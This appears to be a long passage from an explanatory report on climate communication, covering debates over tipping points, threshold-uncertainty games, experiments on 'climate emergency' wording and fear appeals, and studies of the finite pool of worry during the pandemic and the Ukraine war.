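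Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the idea of tipping points is much use to policymakers. They argue that to govern a tipping point, a government should be able to say what it would do if, and only if, it knew that one was close. Coastal planners can answer, because some of them already plan for the collapse of an ice sheet. For most other tipping points, the only proposals are geoengineering and faster emission cuts, which are worth making anyway. Tipping points also don't create the kind of public shock that makes new laws easier to pass, because, as Kopp told Grist, nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

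Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that even participants in the climate talks commonly mistook the agreed temperature targets for tipping points. Kopp and colleagues want people to treat 1.5°C as a policy benchmark for limiting cumulative harm, and they write that "every fraction of a degree of warming matters".

Timothy Lenton, whose work did much to popularize climate tipping points, replied in Grist that tipping points are real and well established, and that the critique might lead readers to think otherwise. He said it misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term, and that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risk. Harvey (2024) quotes a report with more than 200 contributors on the size of that risk: "our best models likely underestimate tipping point risks".

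Lenton is right that the phenomenon matters, but Kopp and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Researchers who study tipping still dispute how to define it. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) agree that current definitions are ambiguous, and fear that the concept could fall from favour as catastrophe theory did, a branch of mathematics that was fashionable in the 1970s until it was applied too loosely. They propose defining a tipping *event* as a lasting shift driven by self-amplifying feedback, without requiring it to be abrupt or irreversible.

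Crossing a threshold is not the same as tipping. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) points out that whether a system tips also depends on how long the temperature stays above the threshold, so a slow system such as an ice sheet may survive a brief overshoot. Börner and Dijkstra add that tipping can come long after the crossing, or without any crossing if the climate changes fast enough. Even someone who knew the exact threshold therefore couldn't treat the day it is crossed as a deadline after which action no longer helps.

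Some researchers seem to have changed their vocabulary in response. Climate Matters' *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?* suggests that they are "taking refuge" in the term "overshoot" because it has a firmer definition.

### Do tipping points alarm people?

Lenton and his critics disagree about how people react to talk of tipping points, and experiments can test that. Formanski and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment in Germany in the summer of 2020, with 381 people in four groups. One group read that warming would continue steadily and saw a graph with a straight line. Another read that the climate would pass tipping points and change abruptly, and saw a line that curved upwards. A third read only general facts about climate change, and the last read nothing.

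Readers understood the tipping-point message. They rated abrupt changes as more likely than people who read about steady warming did (5.57 against 4.81 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations). But the message did not make them see climate change as a greater risk. The results were about 81 times more likely if the messages made no difference to perceived risk than if they did. The message also did not change people's belief that they could do something about the problem. People who saw either graph pledged about €7 more of a possible €50 prize to an environmental group than people who read nothing, and which graph they saw made no difference.

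*Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) used longer texts and a larger sample of 851 Norwegian adults. Participants rated their concern, read a text about either tipping points or climate change in general, and then rated their concern again. On a five-point scale where lower numbers mean more concern, the average in the tipping-point group moved from 2.46 to 2.37, while the other group's average stayed at 2.54.

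The reported effect is 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.27, and Nadeau and colleagues call it very small. Even that figure overstates the effect, because it doesn't adjust for differences between the groups at the start. They were 0.08 points apart before they read anything and 0.17 points apart afterwards, so nearly half of the final gap already existed. Most of the change came from people who had already agreed that they were concerned and now agreed completely.

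The two results are compatible. Formanski and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of 0.35 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed one as small as the Norwegian effect. Their participants were also mostly educated and already worried, which left little room for more worry. In Norway, only 13 per cent of people could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point before the experiment, and a two- or three-minute text may not teach an unfamiliar idea.

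The two experiments give little support to either side. Lenton's experience that the idea of tipping points helps people grasp the risk may hold for a lecture or a long conversation, but a short text barely changed readers' concern. The German data didn't support the critics' fear that the idea makes people fatalistic. Neither experiment included a deadline, so they don't show how people respond to one or to its passing.

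### When the threshold could be anywhere

If nobody knows where a dangerous threshold lies, any fraction of a degree could cross it. The message that "every fraction of a degree matters" therefore follows from the message that "there are dangerous thresholds," even though the two sound like rivals.

Suppose an ice sheet has a threshold somewhere between 1.5°C and 3.5°C of warming, and every value in that range is equally likely. The range covers 20 tenths of a degree, so each tenth has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the threshold. The probability of having crossed it at a temperature T within the range is:

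P(T) = (T − 1.5) / 2

| Warming reached | Chance that the threshold is already behind | Chance that the next tenth crosses it, if it is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0% | 5% |
| 2.0°C | 25% | 6.7% |
| 2.5°C | 50% | 10% |
| 3.0°C | 75% | 20% |

Judged before the warming happens, each tenth of a degree adds the same five percentage points to the chance of crossing the threshold. If crossing it would do £10 trillion of damage, avoiding any one of those tenths is worth £500 billion on average, whether it is the tenth above 1.5°C or the tenth above 3.0°C. It would make sense to speak of a last chance only if scientists knew where the threshold was. If they knew it was at exactly 2.5°C, avoiding the tenth just below it would be worth the whole £10 trillion, and avoiding any other tenth would be worth nothing as far as this ice sheet is concerned.

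The right-hand column gives a reason not to give up after warming passes a limit. At 2.5°C, warming may already have crossed the threshold, but if it hasn't, the next tenth of a degree is twice as likely to cross it as the first tenth was. Having several thresholds strengthens the point. If four systems each had this range, every tenth would add 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the expected number of crossings.

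The steps are equal only because the distribution is assumed to be flat, which is a simplification. For the Atlantic circulation, with a flat range from 1.4°C to 8.0°C, each tenth of a degree would add about 1.5 percentage points of risk, but the best estimate is near 4°C, so the tenths around there should add more. In the ice-sheet example, 1.5°C is a sensible limit because it is the bottom of the range, and staying below it removes the risk entirely. Above that limit, there is still no temperature, and therefore no date, at which further effort becomes pointless.

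### Threshold games

An unknown threshold gives humanity as a whole a good reason to avoid every increment of warming, but it gives each country a much weaker one. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) shows why, using a game that 400 students at a German university played for real money. The students did not know the game was about climate change.

Participants played in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Before choosing, the players proposed a group target and announced how much they intended to give, but these statements were not binding.

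In one version everybody knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In another they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the other two versions, a spinning wheel determined the threshold after everyone had contributed, and any number from 100 to 200 chips was equally likely. The loss was fixed in one of these versions and uncertain in the other.

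| | Threshold known (20 groups) | Threshold uncertain (20 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average group target that players proposed | About 150 chips | About 167 chips |
| Average contribution per group | 151 to 156 chips | 77 to 80 chips |
| Outcome | 18 groups avoided the loss | No group avoided the loss |

Players proposed more but gave about half as much when the threshold was uncertain, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Sixteen of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold gave so little that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of the loss, and all four incurred it when the wheel was spun.

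The incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the nine other players give 15 chips each, or 135 in total. The last player gains by giving 15 chips, because they cost €6 and prevent a loss of €15. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each chip above the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the giver, on top of the €0.05 that every chip returns. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the giver, so buying one benefits the group but loses the buyer money. If nobody buys expensive chips, the pool can't exceed 100. The cheap chips then aren't worth buying either, because below 100 each one costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to the giver.

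This is the ice-sheet calculation from a single country's point of view. Because every increment adds the same small probability, no single contribution decides the outcome, and each player is tempted to leave the effort to others. Many students were more generous than this reasoning predicts and bought their ten cheap chips, but that was not nearly enough.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups succeed when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fail when it is wide, with a fairly sharp dividing line between the two. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, earlier experiments found that players contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual losses. This supports Lenton and his colleagues,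 since telling governments about tipping points may help somewhat even if nobody knows where they are.

A known threshold made people cooperate in the games because they really did lose €15 if they fell short of it. The games therefore don't show that campaigners would get the same effect by announcing a deadline, since missing an announced date carries no such penalty. Governments announced a limit in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which presented 2°C as the "scientific view", and then pledged too little to meet it.

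The games cannot forecast how a climate treaty will turn out, because they involve ten students with equal budgets making one decision, while nearly 200 unequal countries negotiate over the climate every year. But the results do suggest looking for penalties and rewards that don't depend on knowing where a threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which made joining in each country's own interest once enough others had joined.

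## Do alarming messages move the public or make it give up?

Supporters of emergency language expect it to rouse the public, and critics expect it to make people despair. Psychologists have now run experiments relevant to both predictions on more than 100,000 people.

The dispute mixes three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The words "crisis" and "emergency" change what people think.
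- Frightening descriptions of climate change do.
- Alarming words or descriptions make people fatalistic.

Testing how people respond to the phrase "climate emergency" is different from testing how they respond to fear. A newspaper can print the phrase above a cheerful story about solar panels, or describe a deadly heatwave without using it.

### The words "crisis" and "emergency"

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed 2,333 people short news posts that looked like tweets from the Associated Press. Each person's posts used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and covered impacts such as wildfires, responses such as state climate plans, or both. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), the choice of term made no difference to fear, hope, support for climate policy, intended political action or the belief that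 people can solve the problem together. The only effect of "climate emergency" was that readers found the news slightly less credible and less newsworthy.

Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, gave each of 5,137 US residents one of five terms and asked how familiar, concerning and urgent it was. Canada's National Observer (2024) reported that about 70 per cent were concerned when the question used "climate change" or "global warming", 65 per cent when it used "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and 48 per cent when it used "climate justice". "Crisis" and "emergency" did not make the problem seem more urgent either. With roughly 1,000 people per term, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation, so it is very unlikely to have missed a large benefit from either word.

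"Climate justice" is the least alarming of the five terms and scored worst, so the slightly lower concern in response to "crisis" and "emergency" doesn't show that people resent alarm. Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues found that people who didn't recognize a term generally expressed less concern and less willingness to act, and they therefore recommend familiar words.

*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* reports the widest test of vocabulary. It compared ten terms, including "global heating", "carbon pollution" and "global boiling", across two experiments with 6,132 people, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States. Whichever term they read, 74 per cent of people in the first experiment and 57 per cent in the second were willing to act. The terms didn't change concern or support for policies such as carbon taxes either,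 according to a summary by the British Psychological Society.

Grist describes two earlier studies in which "climate crisis" backfired. In a 2013 experiment, college students who read about the "climate crisis" were the least concerned. In a 2020 study in Taiwan, *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, the term backfired among people with a conservative outlook. Feldman and Hart found neither effect. The words may no longer surprise people enough to help or to backfire. By one count that Grist cites, "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times as common.

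So a campaigner who switches from "climate change" to "climate emergency" in a single message should expect to gain almost no persuasive effect and lose very little. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) responds to the wording studies by arguing that accurate, precise language matters in journalism, policy and law whether or not it moves readers.

### Why fear might backfire

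A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to make people act against it. The usual theory of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In outline:

1. A person judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems real, they become afraid and ask whether they can do anything that would work.
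3. If they think they can, they deal with the danger.
4. If they think they can't, they deal with the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the messenger.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a mole is likely to turn cancerous. If the doctor says a surgeon can remove it next week, the frightened patient will book the appointment. If the doctor says there is no treatment, the patient can reduce the fear only by thinking about something else or deciding that the doctor is wrong. The doctor describes the same danger in both cases, but the patient responds differently because of efficacy beliefs, which are beliefs about whether one's own or a group's actions can make a difference.

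Frightening people about climate change seems unlikely to work well, because nobody can remove the danger alone. A person who cuts their emissions by five tonnes a year reduces the world total of about 42 billion tonnes by roughly one part in eight billion. Someone who understands this may be able to act but still think it won't help. On this theory, a frightening message about climate change needs to persuade people that many others will act too, or that political systems can respond.

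A related idea is that fear helps up to a point and hurts beyond it. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults how strongly they felt each of ten emotions. Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread may be fear too intense to be useful. The evidence for this is thin. They asked about emotions in general rather than about the climate, and they didn't try to induce any of them. They also ran 30 tests, comparing ten emotions with three outcomes, and found three significant results, where chance alone would produce one or two at the usual threshold.

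The best-known experiments on backfire, reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), tested a different mechanism. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is fair, because the victims of climate change will include children who did nothing to cause it. People who hold that belief strongly can protect it by doubting the warning. In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming with either a dire or a hopeful ending, and the dire ending made strong believers in a just world more sceptical. In the second, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was either just or unjust, and then watched frightening videos. Those who had unscrambled the "just" sentences were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

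Campaigners and journalists have cited these results for years, but an experiment with about 22 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Few climate messages have effects close to that size. Much larger experiments have since tested gloomy messages.

### Frightening content in the large experiments

Researchers now often run tournaments, or megastudies, which test many messages at once on the same people and with the same outcomes. The largest on climate change, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises that experts had proposed, or to a passage from a literary text. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

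Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and chose whether to share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. The researchers paid for one tree for each page of 60 numbers that a participant searched for a particular pattern of digits, up to eight pages.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other message, and raised it even among people who mostly don't believe in climate change. But its readers planted fewer trees than readers of the literary passage, and the message reduced support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate.

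These results partly support Feinberg and Willer. None of the messages lowered average belief in climate change, so gloomy messages don't generally make people sceptical. The fall in policy support among doubters is closer to what Feinberg and Willer predicted, but Vlasceanu and colleagues do not report testing whether a threat to people's belief in a just world caused it.

The tree-planting result is the best evidence that gloom reduces effort, and it has at least two explanations. Readers may have felt that a few trees were futile against so large a problem, as the theory of fear appeals predicts. Or they may have been short of time. The four messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and people who have spent several minutes on a survey may not want to search pages of numbers. Some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for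 time, so time may not fully explain the result.

A second task, done by some of the same participants, helps to separate the two explanations. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave people in six countries a series of choices between resting and clicking boxes quickly to earn a larger donation. Both options took ten seconds. Half the donations went to a charity that cuts carbon emissions and half to one that provides food.

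People who had read the literary passage worked harder for the food charity than for the climate. The gloomy message removed that gap, raising work for the climate by about 3 per cent relative to work for food. If the message had made climate action seem futile, the gap should have widened.

The result is tentative. Cutler and colleagues analysed only 3,055 of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, mainly because the others missed too many choices or misunderstood the instructions. They tested 11 messages without using a stricter threshold for significance, and a second measure of motivation, estimated with a computer model, didn't confirm the effect of the gloomy message. The result still makes the helplessness explanation of the missing trees less convincing.

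Fear did better in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), a tournament comparing interventions among 7,624 American adults. The exercise that most increased people's intentions to act asked them to imagine living in a bad future that could result from failing to deal with climate change. It made them more afraid, angrier and more aware of the risk. Imagining a good future that could result from climate action didn't significantly increase intentions.

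The frightening exercise increased people's intentions to act without strengthening their belief that the actions would help. Information about how much various actions reduce emissions strengthened that belief but did not increase intentions. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory of fear appeals, in which people's response to a threat depends mainly on whether they believe action will help. But the exercise presented the bad future as preventable, so it already implied that action could work. A message that described the same future as inevitable might have done much worse, but the experiment did not test one.

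The most recent tournament, by contrast, seems to favor hopeful messages over alarming ones. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents and measured advocacy rather than private habits. The most consistently effective message described how the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign, helped win a major US climate law, and told readers that taking part would make them happier and better connected. It increased political advocacy by 6 percentage points and efforts to raise public awareness, such as signing up for newsletters or committing to attend marches, by 10 points. A message that paired frightening facts with injustice and possible solutions did less well. Follow-up experiments suggested that efficacy (the belief that action works) and positive emotion each contributed, and that combining them worked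 better than either alone.

Madalina Vlasceanu, a senior author of the study, said in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) that she had long assumed people need to be scared before they act, "but it doesn't work" for collective action. The results support a weaker claim, because none of the 17 messages was a plain description of catastrophe like the one in the 63-country study. The experiment instead compared hope with mixtures that included threat. Another of the most effective messages also warned readers that climate change was spoiling America's sacred landscapes, and urged them to fight "before it is too late".

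Goldwert and colleagues also measured two actions, writing to a political representative and donating real money. In the group that read no message, 41 per cent wrote a letter, which the researchers delivered. The message that increased letter-writing the most presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and action as patriotic. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise 41 per cent to about 47 per cent. The warning about sacred landscapes increased donations the most. The hopeful message about the Sunrise Movement did not have the largest effect on either action.

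These results don't consistently favor hope over fear, and an experiment by Feldman and Hart (2018) helps explain why. News texts about climate action increased hope and reduced fear, but both emotions could increase support for climate policy. Replacing a frightening story with a hopeful one can therefore remove one motive while adding another. Frightening content seems to make people pass a message on, and it sometimes makes them intend to act, but it can also reduce support among people who doubt the science.

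### Has alarm made people fatalistic?

The most quoted figures on this question come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75 per cent thought the future was frightening, and 56 per cent thought humanity was doomed.

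These figures show how common such thoughts were in mid-2021, but not what caused them. Every respondent had grown up with news about climate change, so there was no comparison group that had heard only calm language, nor was there a survey of the same people from before the declarations spread. Disasters are an obvious alternative cause. Worry tended to be greater in poorer countries that are more exposed to climate damage, and among the richer countries it was highest in Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires. Young people who thought their government was failing them also tended to be more distressed. Any of these could produce the same percentages even if campaigners' language had no effect.

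Agreeing that humanity is doomed is also not quite the same as fatalism, because someone may agree out of despair at present governments and still think that different governments could prevent the worst.

Researchers can show that rhetoric causes fatalism only by exposing some people to it and not others, then asking both groups what they think can be done. A few experiments come close. In Feldman and Hart's 2021 study, people who read about climate impacts had less hope and weaker efficacy beliefs than people who read about climate action. Because the study compared these two kinds of story with each other, the result could equally mean that bad news weakens efficacy beliefs or that stories about action strengthen them.

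The clearest case of news weakening efficacy beliefs involves pessimism about politics. Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, distinguished three such beliefs:

- Internal efficacy is the belief that one is able to take part in politics.
- External efficacy is the belief that the political system will respond.
- Response efficacy is the belief that the actions would reduce the problem.

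Reading a single news story that suggested the political system would not respond to citizens lowered people's belief that it would. People who scored higher on any of the three efficacy beliefs were more likely to say that they would take political action on climate change. A story can therefore discourage people without describing any climate disaster, and a frightening story need not discourage them if it doesn't weaken these beliefs.

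Repeated bad news hasn't made people give up either. *Fanning the flames or burning out?* (2023), by Christofer Skurka, Jessica Myrick and Yin Yang, reports one experiment in which people read threatening news stories for three days in a row, and another in which they saw headlines for seven. One headline warned that summers could become "too hot for humans", and its milder version said they could be warmer than usual for many people. Over the seven days, fear rose, then levelled off after about six exposures, while people's belief that they could make a difference increased steadily.

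In Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences*, Skurka suggests that people may cope with a threat by convincing themselves that they have some control over it. But efficacy rose just as much among people who saw the milder headlines, so the threat probably wasn't the cause. Thinking about the climate or answering the same questions every day may have been enough to raise efficacy. The samples were mostly young, female and already concerned, according to Business in Vancouver's *Does 'doom-and-gloom' climate news motivate or paralyze you?* Myrick says people in the three-day experiment became more afraid and less hopeful, although the published summary describes the effect on hope as inconsistent.

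Other studies also found small or no effects. The German tipping-point experiment, *Tipping points ahead?*, also found no change in efficacy beliefs. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a trial in which 1,039 people aged 14 to 18 were studied using a video, less than two minutes long, of a teenager taking an action-oriented stance. The video increased hope and the sense of agency but didn't reduce anxiety or increase intentions to act.

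These experiments mostly measured efficacy beliefs, which are close to fatalism but not identical to it. A person who thinks their own efforts are useless may still trust governments and engineers to solve the problem. Research so far has not shown that alarming messages make the general public fatalistic, and the strongest version of that claim, that a single frightening article makes most readers give up, is probably false.

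### What a single exposure leaves out

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, while the public has heard about a climate emergency for years. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied. That left about 435 people for each message, too few to tell whether effects of the original size had lasted.

What people say they will do is also a poor guide to what they do. In the group that read no message in that study, 65 per cent committed to attending a climate march, but only 19 per cent reported signing a petition and 16 per cent sharing a video, both of which take much less effort. An effect on commitments may therefore shrink or disappear when people have to act. The letters, donations and trees are more convincing because they involved action, although they are still small tasks in a paid online survey.

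A deeper problem is that people in the comparison groups, who read "climate change", had already met "climate emergency" many times elsewhere, so the experiments measure the effect of one more exposure and not of the whole campaign. Participants also largely accepted the idea already. Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief in climate change with four statements, one of which was that climate change is a global emergency, and the average rating across the four was 85.7 out of 100. An experiment in 2022 or 2023 could not detect whether the word had helped to produce that agreement in earlier years, or whether it had already caused despair.

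Emergency language might also work by getting climate change more attention, even if it doesn't change how anyone reacts to a given article. An editor who thinks of climate change as an emergency may run more stories about it, and a legislature that has declared one may hold more debates. Myrick argues that daily coverage may matter more than how frightening each story is, because people treat topics they see often as important. Experiments can't capture the effect of more coverage, since the researcher decides how much everyone reads.

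*Framing the climate crisis* describes a computer analysis that looked for dread and fatalism in how journalists and campaign groups responded to IPCC reports between 2013 and 2022. The tone and content changed little. "Climate emergency" became a common phrase during those years, so the vocabulary may have changed more than the stories did. A better test would compare newspapers that changed their language, as the Guardian did in 2019, with similar papers that didn't, and count how many climate stories each published before and after.

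## The finite pool of worry and crisis fatigue

A messaging experiment tests one alarming message about one threat, but people face several threats at once and hear about some of them for years. If people can only worry about so much, alarm about the climate might reduce their worry about other problems, or fade as soon as a more pressing danger appears. Even without a competing danger, alarm may fade if it goes on long enough.

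### Fourteen farmers

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who published on the idea in 1991. Weber (2006) brought it into the climate debate in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, warning that making global warming more vivid could reduce concern about other risks. Weber therefore advised scientists and policymakers to consider all the risks they want the public to keep in mind.

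Weber's climate evidence came from an experiment with Argentine farmers. *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) describes it in full. The farmers planned the next season's crops for two pieces of land. They then received a forecast of La Niña, which tends to bring them a dry spring, and planned again. Each time, they rated their worry about four risks from 0 to 10.

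| Risk | Average worry before the forecast | Average worry after it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

The result Weber reported in 2006 was that worry about politics fell although the political situation had not changed. But worry about input prices rose twice as much as worry about the climate, and total worry rose by 2.4 points, which could not happen if the pool were a fixed size. The study also had only 14 participants, all farmers. The fall in political worry was significant only by a lenient standard, and no comparison group gave ratings twice without seeing a forecast.

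Yet the study of the farmers is still one of the few tests of how rising worry about the climate affects other worries. Most later researchers have tested whether a pandemic or a war reduces worry about the climate, and few have tested whether climate alarm reduces worry about, say, disease or poverty. Such a reduction would be the psychological counterpart of Hulme's complaint that one emergency crowds out other causes.

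### What should happen when a second threat appears

The finite pool of worry is easy to confuse with two other hypotheses, the finite pool of attention and crisis fatigue. According to the finite pool of attention, threats compete for people's attention even when worry about each one persists. Crisis fatigue is a declining response to a threat after long or repeated exposure to alarm about it, and it can occur without a competing threat.

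Suppose a woman rates her worry about the climate at 6 and her worry about money at 4. She follows the news for 30 minutes a day, 18 of them on the climate and 12 on the economy. When a pandemic arrives, she rates her worry about it at 5 and reads about it for 20 minutes a day.

If her worry is limited to 10 points, only 5 are left for everything else, and her worry about the climate drops to 3. If only her attention is limited, the climate gets 6 of the remaining 10 minutes and still worries her as much as before. If she is tired of hearing about the climate, her worry about it might fall by half a point over the year with or without a pandemic. Psychologists also describe an opposite effect, affect generalization, in which fear of one threat spreads to others.

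| Hypothesis | Worry about the climate a year later (was 6) | Minutes a day on climate news (was 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | 3 | No definite prediction |
| Finite pool of attention | 6 | 6 |
| Crisis fatigue | 5.5, with or without a pandemic | 16, with or without a pandemic |
| Affect generalization | 7 | No definite prediction |

The end of the pandemic should also distinguish the two explanations. Worry or attention that the pandemic displaced should come back, but a reader who was tired of climate news has no particular reason to return to it.

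### The pandemic as a test

Before 2020, the best evidence for a finite pool of worry came from the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, when concern about the climate fell in Britain and the United States. Covid-19 was a larger and more sudden shock. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 UK residents in April 2019, 1,858 of whom answered again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown.

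Of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent Covid-19. As threats to the UK alone, the two were about level.

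This panel is also useful for judging emergency language, because it spans the months when the phrase "climate emergency" became common in Britain. The first survey closed on 12 April 2019, just before Extinction Rebellion's blockades in London and less than three weeks before the House of Commons voted to declare a climate emergency. Perceived seriousness hardly changed between surveys. People who had heard about Extinction Rebellion or the school strikes did not change their views significantly more than people who hadn't. Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic may have cancelled out a rise that the protests would otherwise have caused. They also suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

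Weber later helped run one of the largest tests of the hypothesis, and the results went against it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) studied the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. People who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about the climate too.

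That last correlation could hide a modest trade-off between threats, because someone having an anxious month may rate every threat higher. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a pool of fixed size. Attention didn't behave like a simple fixed quantity either, because tweets and news about unemployment and the economy increased along with those about Covid-19. A new threat seems to draw attention away from unrelated topics and towards related ones.

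Not all surveys found the same change in climate concern during the pandemic. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review the earlier tests and mention a small fall in Norway. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) found that concern in Germany was, if anything, higher for a time.

### Why tweets and surveys disagree

The change was much larger on social media. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that Facebook users in the United States shared 80 per cent less climate content as Covid-19 spread in spring 2020. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) found in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* that there were fewer tweets about climate change when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though Twitter had more active users and there were more hurricanes and wildfires to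 discuss. The remaining tweets also expressed less fear and anger, which Smirnov and Hsieh took as support for a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) confirmed the pattern in nearly 24 million tweets.

Evensen and colleagues found both patterns in one country. While their panel's views held steady, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 per cent to 0.064 per cent. People almost certainly did tweet less about the climate. Additional tweets about the pandemic would also lower the share, but they could explain the whole drop only if the total number of tweets had more than doubled.

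The calmer tone is weaker evidence, because different people may have been tweeting. Suppose 60 of 100 climate tweets are fearful and 40 are calm, each from a different person. When the pandemic arrives, 40 of the fearful users and 10 of the calm ones tweet about Covid-19 instead. That leaves 20 fearful climate tweets and 30 calm ones, so the fearful share falls from 60 to 40 per cent although nobody's feelings about the climate have changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and also know how those who stopped tweeting about the climate felt.

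Surveys have the opposite bias, because they raise climate change with people who may not have thought about it for weeks but can truthfully answer that it is a serious threat. Evensen and colleagues asked about seriousness and belief, which are closer to settled opinions than to emotions, and they recommend measuring feelings more directly. The pandemic clearly reduced how much people talked about climate change, but it barely changed how dangerous they thought it was. It is harder to say whether they worried about it less, although Sisco and colleagues asked about worry directly and found no decline.

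### War in Europe

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was another sudden threat. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys from January 2022 and the following autumn, with a sample of 27,000 across the 27 European Union countries. Fear of climate change rose in 19 countries, stayed the same in eight and fell in none. The rise was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, which is the only hint that the two fears competed.

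The weather is an obvious alternative explanation. Between the two surveys, Europe had what was then its hottest summer on record and a severe drought, so fear of climate change might have risen even more without the war.

*The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe* (D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca, 2025) found a fall in worry about climate change over a shorter interval. It used about 5,000 interviews from nine countries where a survey happened to be under way when the war began. People interviewed in the months after the invasion were less worried than people interviewed in the three months before it, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is one point on a five-point scale, that is equivalent to one person in ten moving down one step. The effect shrank by nearly a quarter after controlling for how often people searched Google for "Ukraine",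 so a shift in attention probably explains some of it.

Both results can be right if worry dipped in spring and recovered by autumn. D’Ecclesiis and colleagues could not follow the effect beyond August, and they compared different people before and after the invasion, so this remains a guess.

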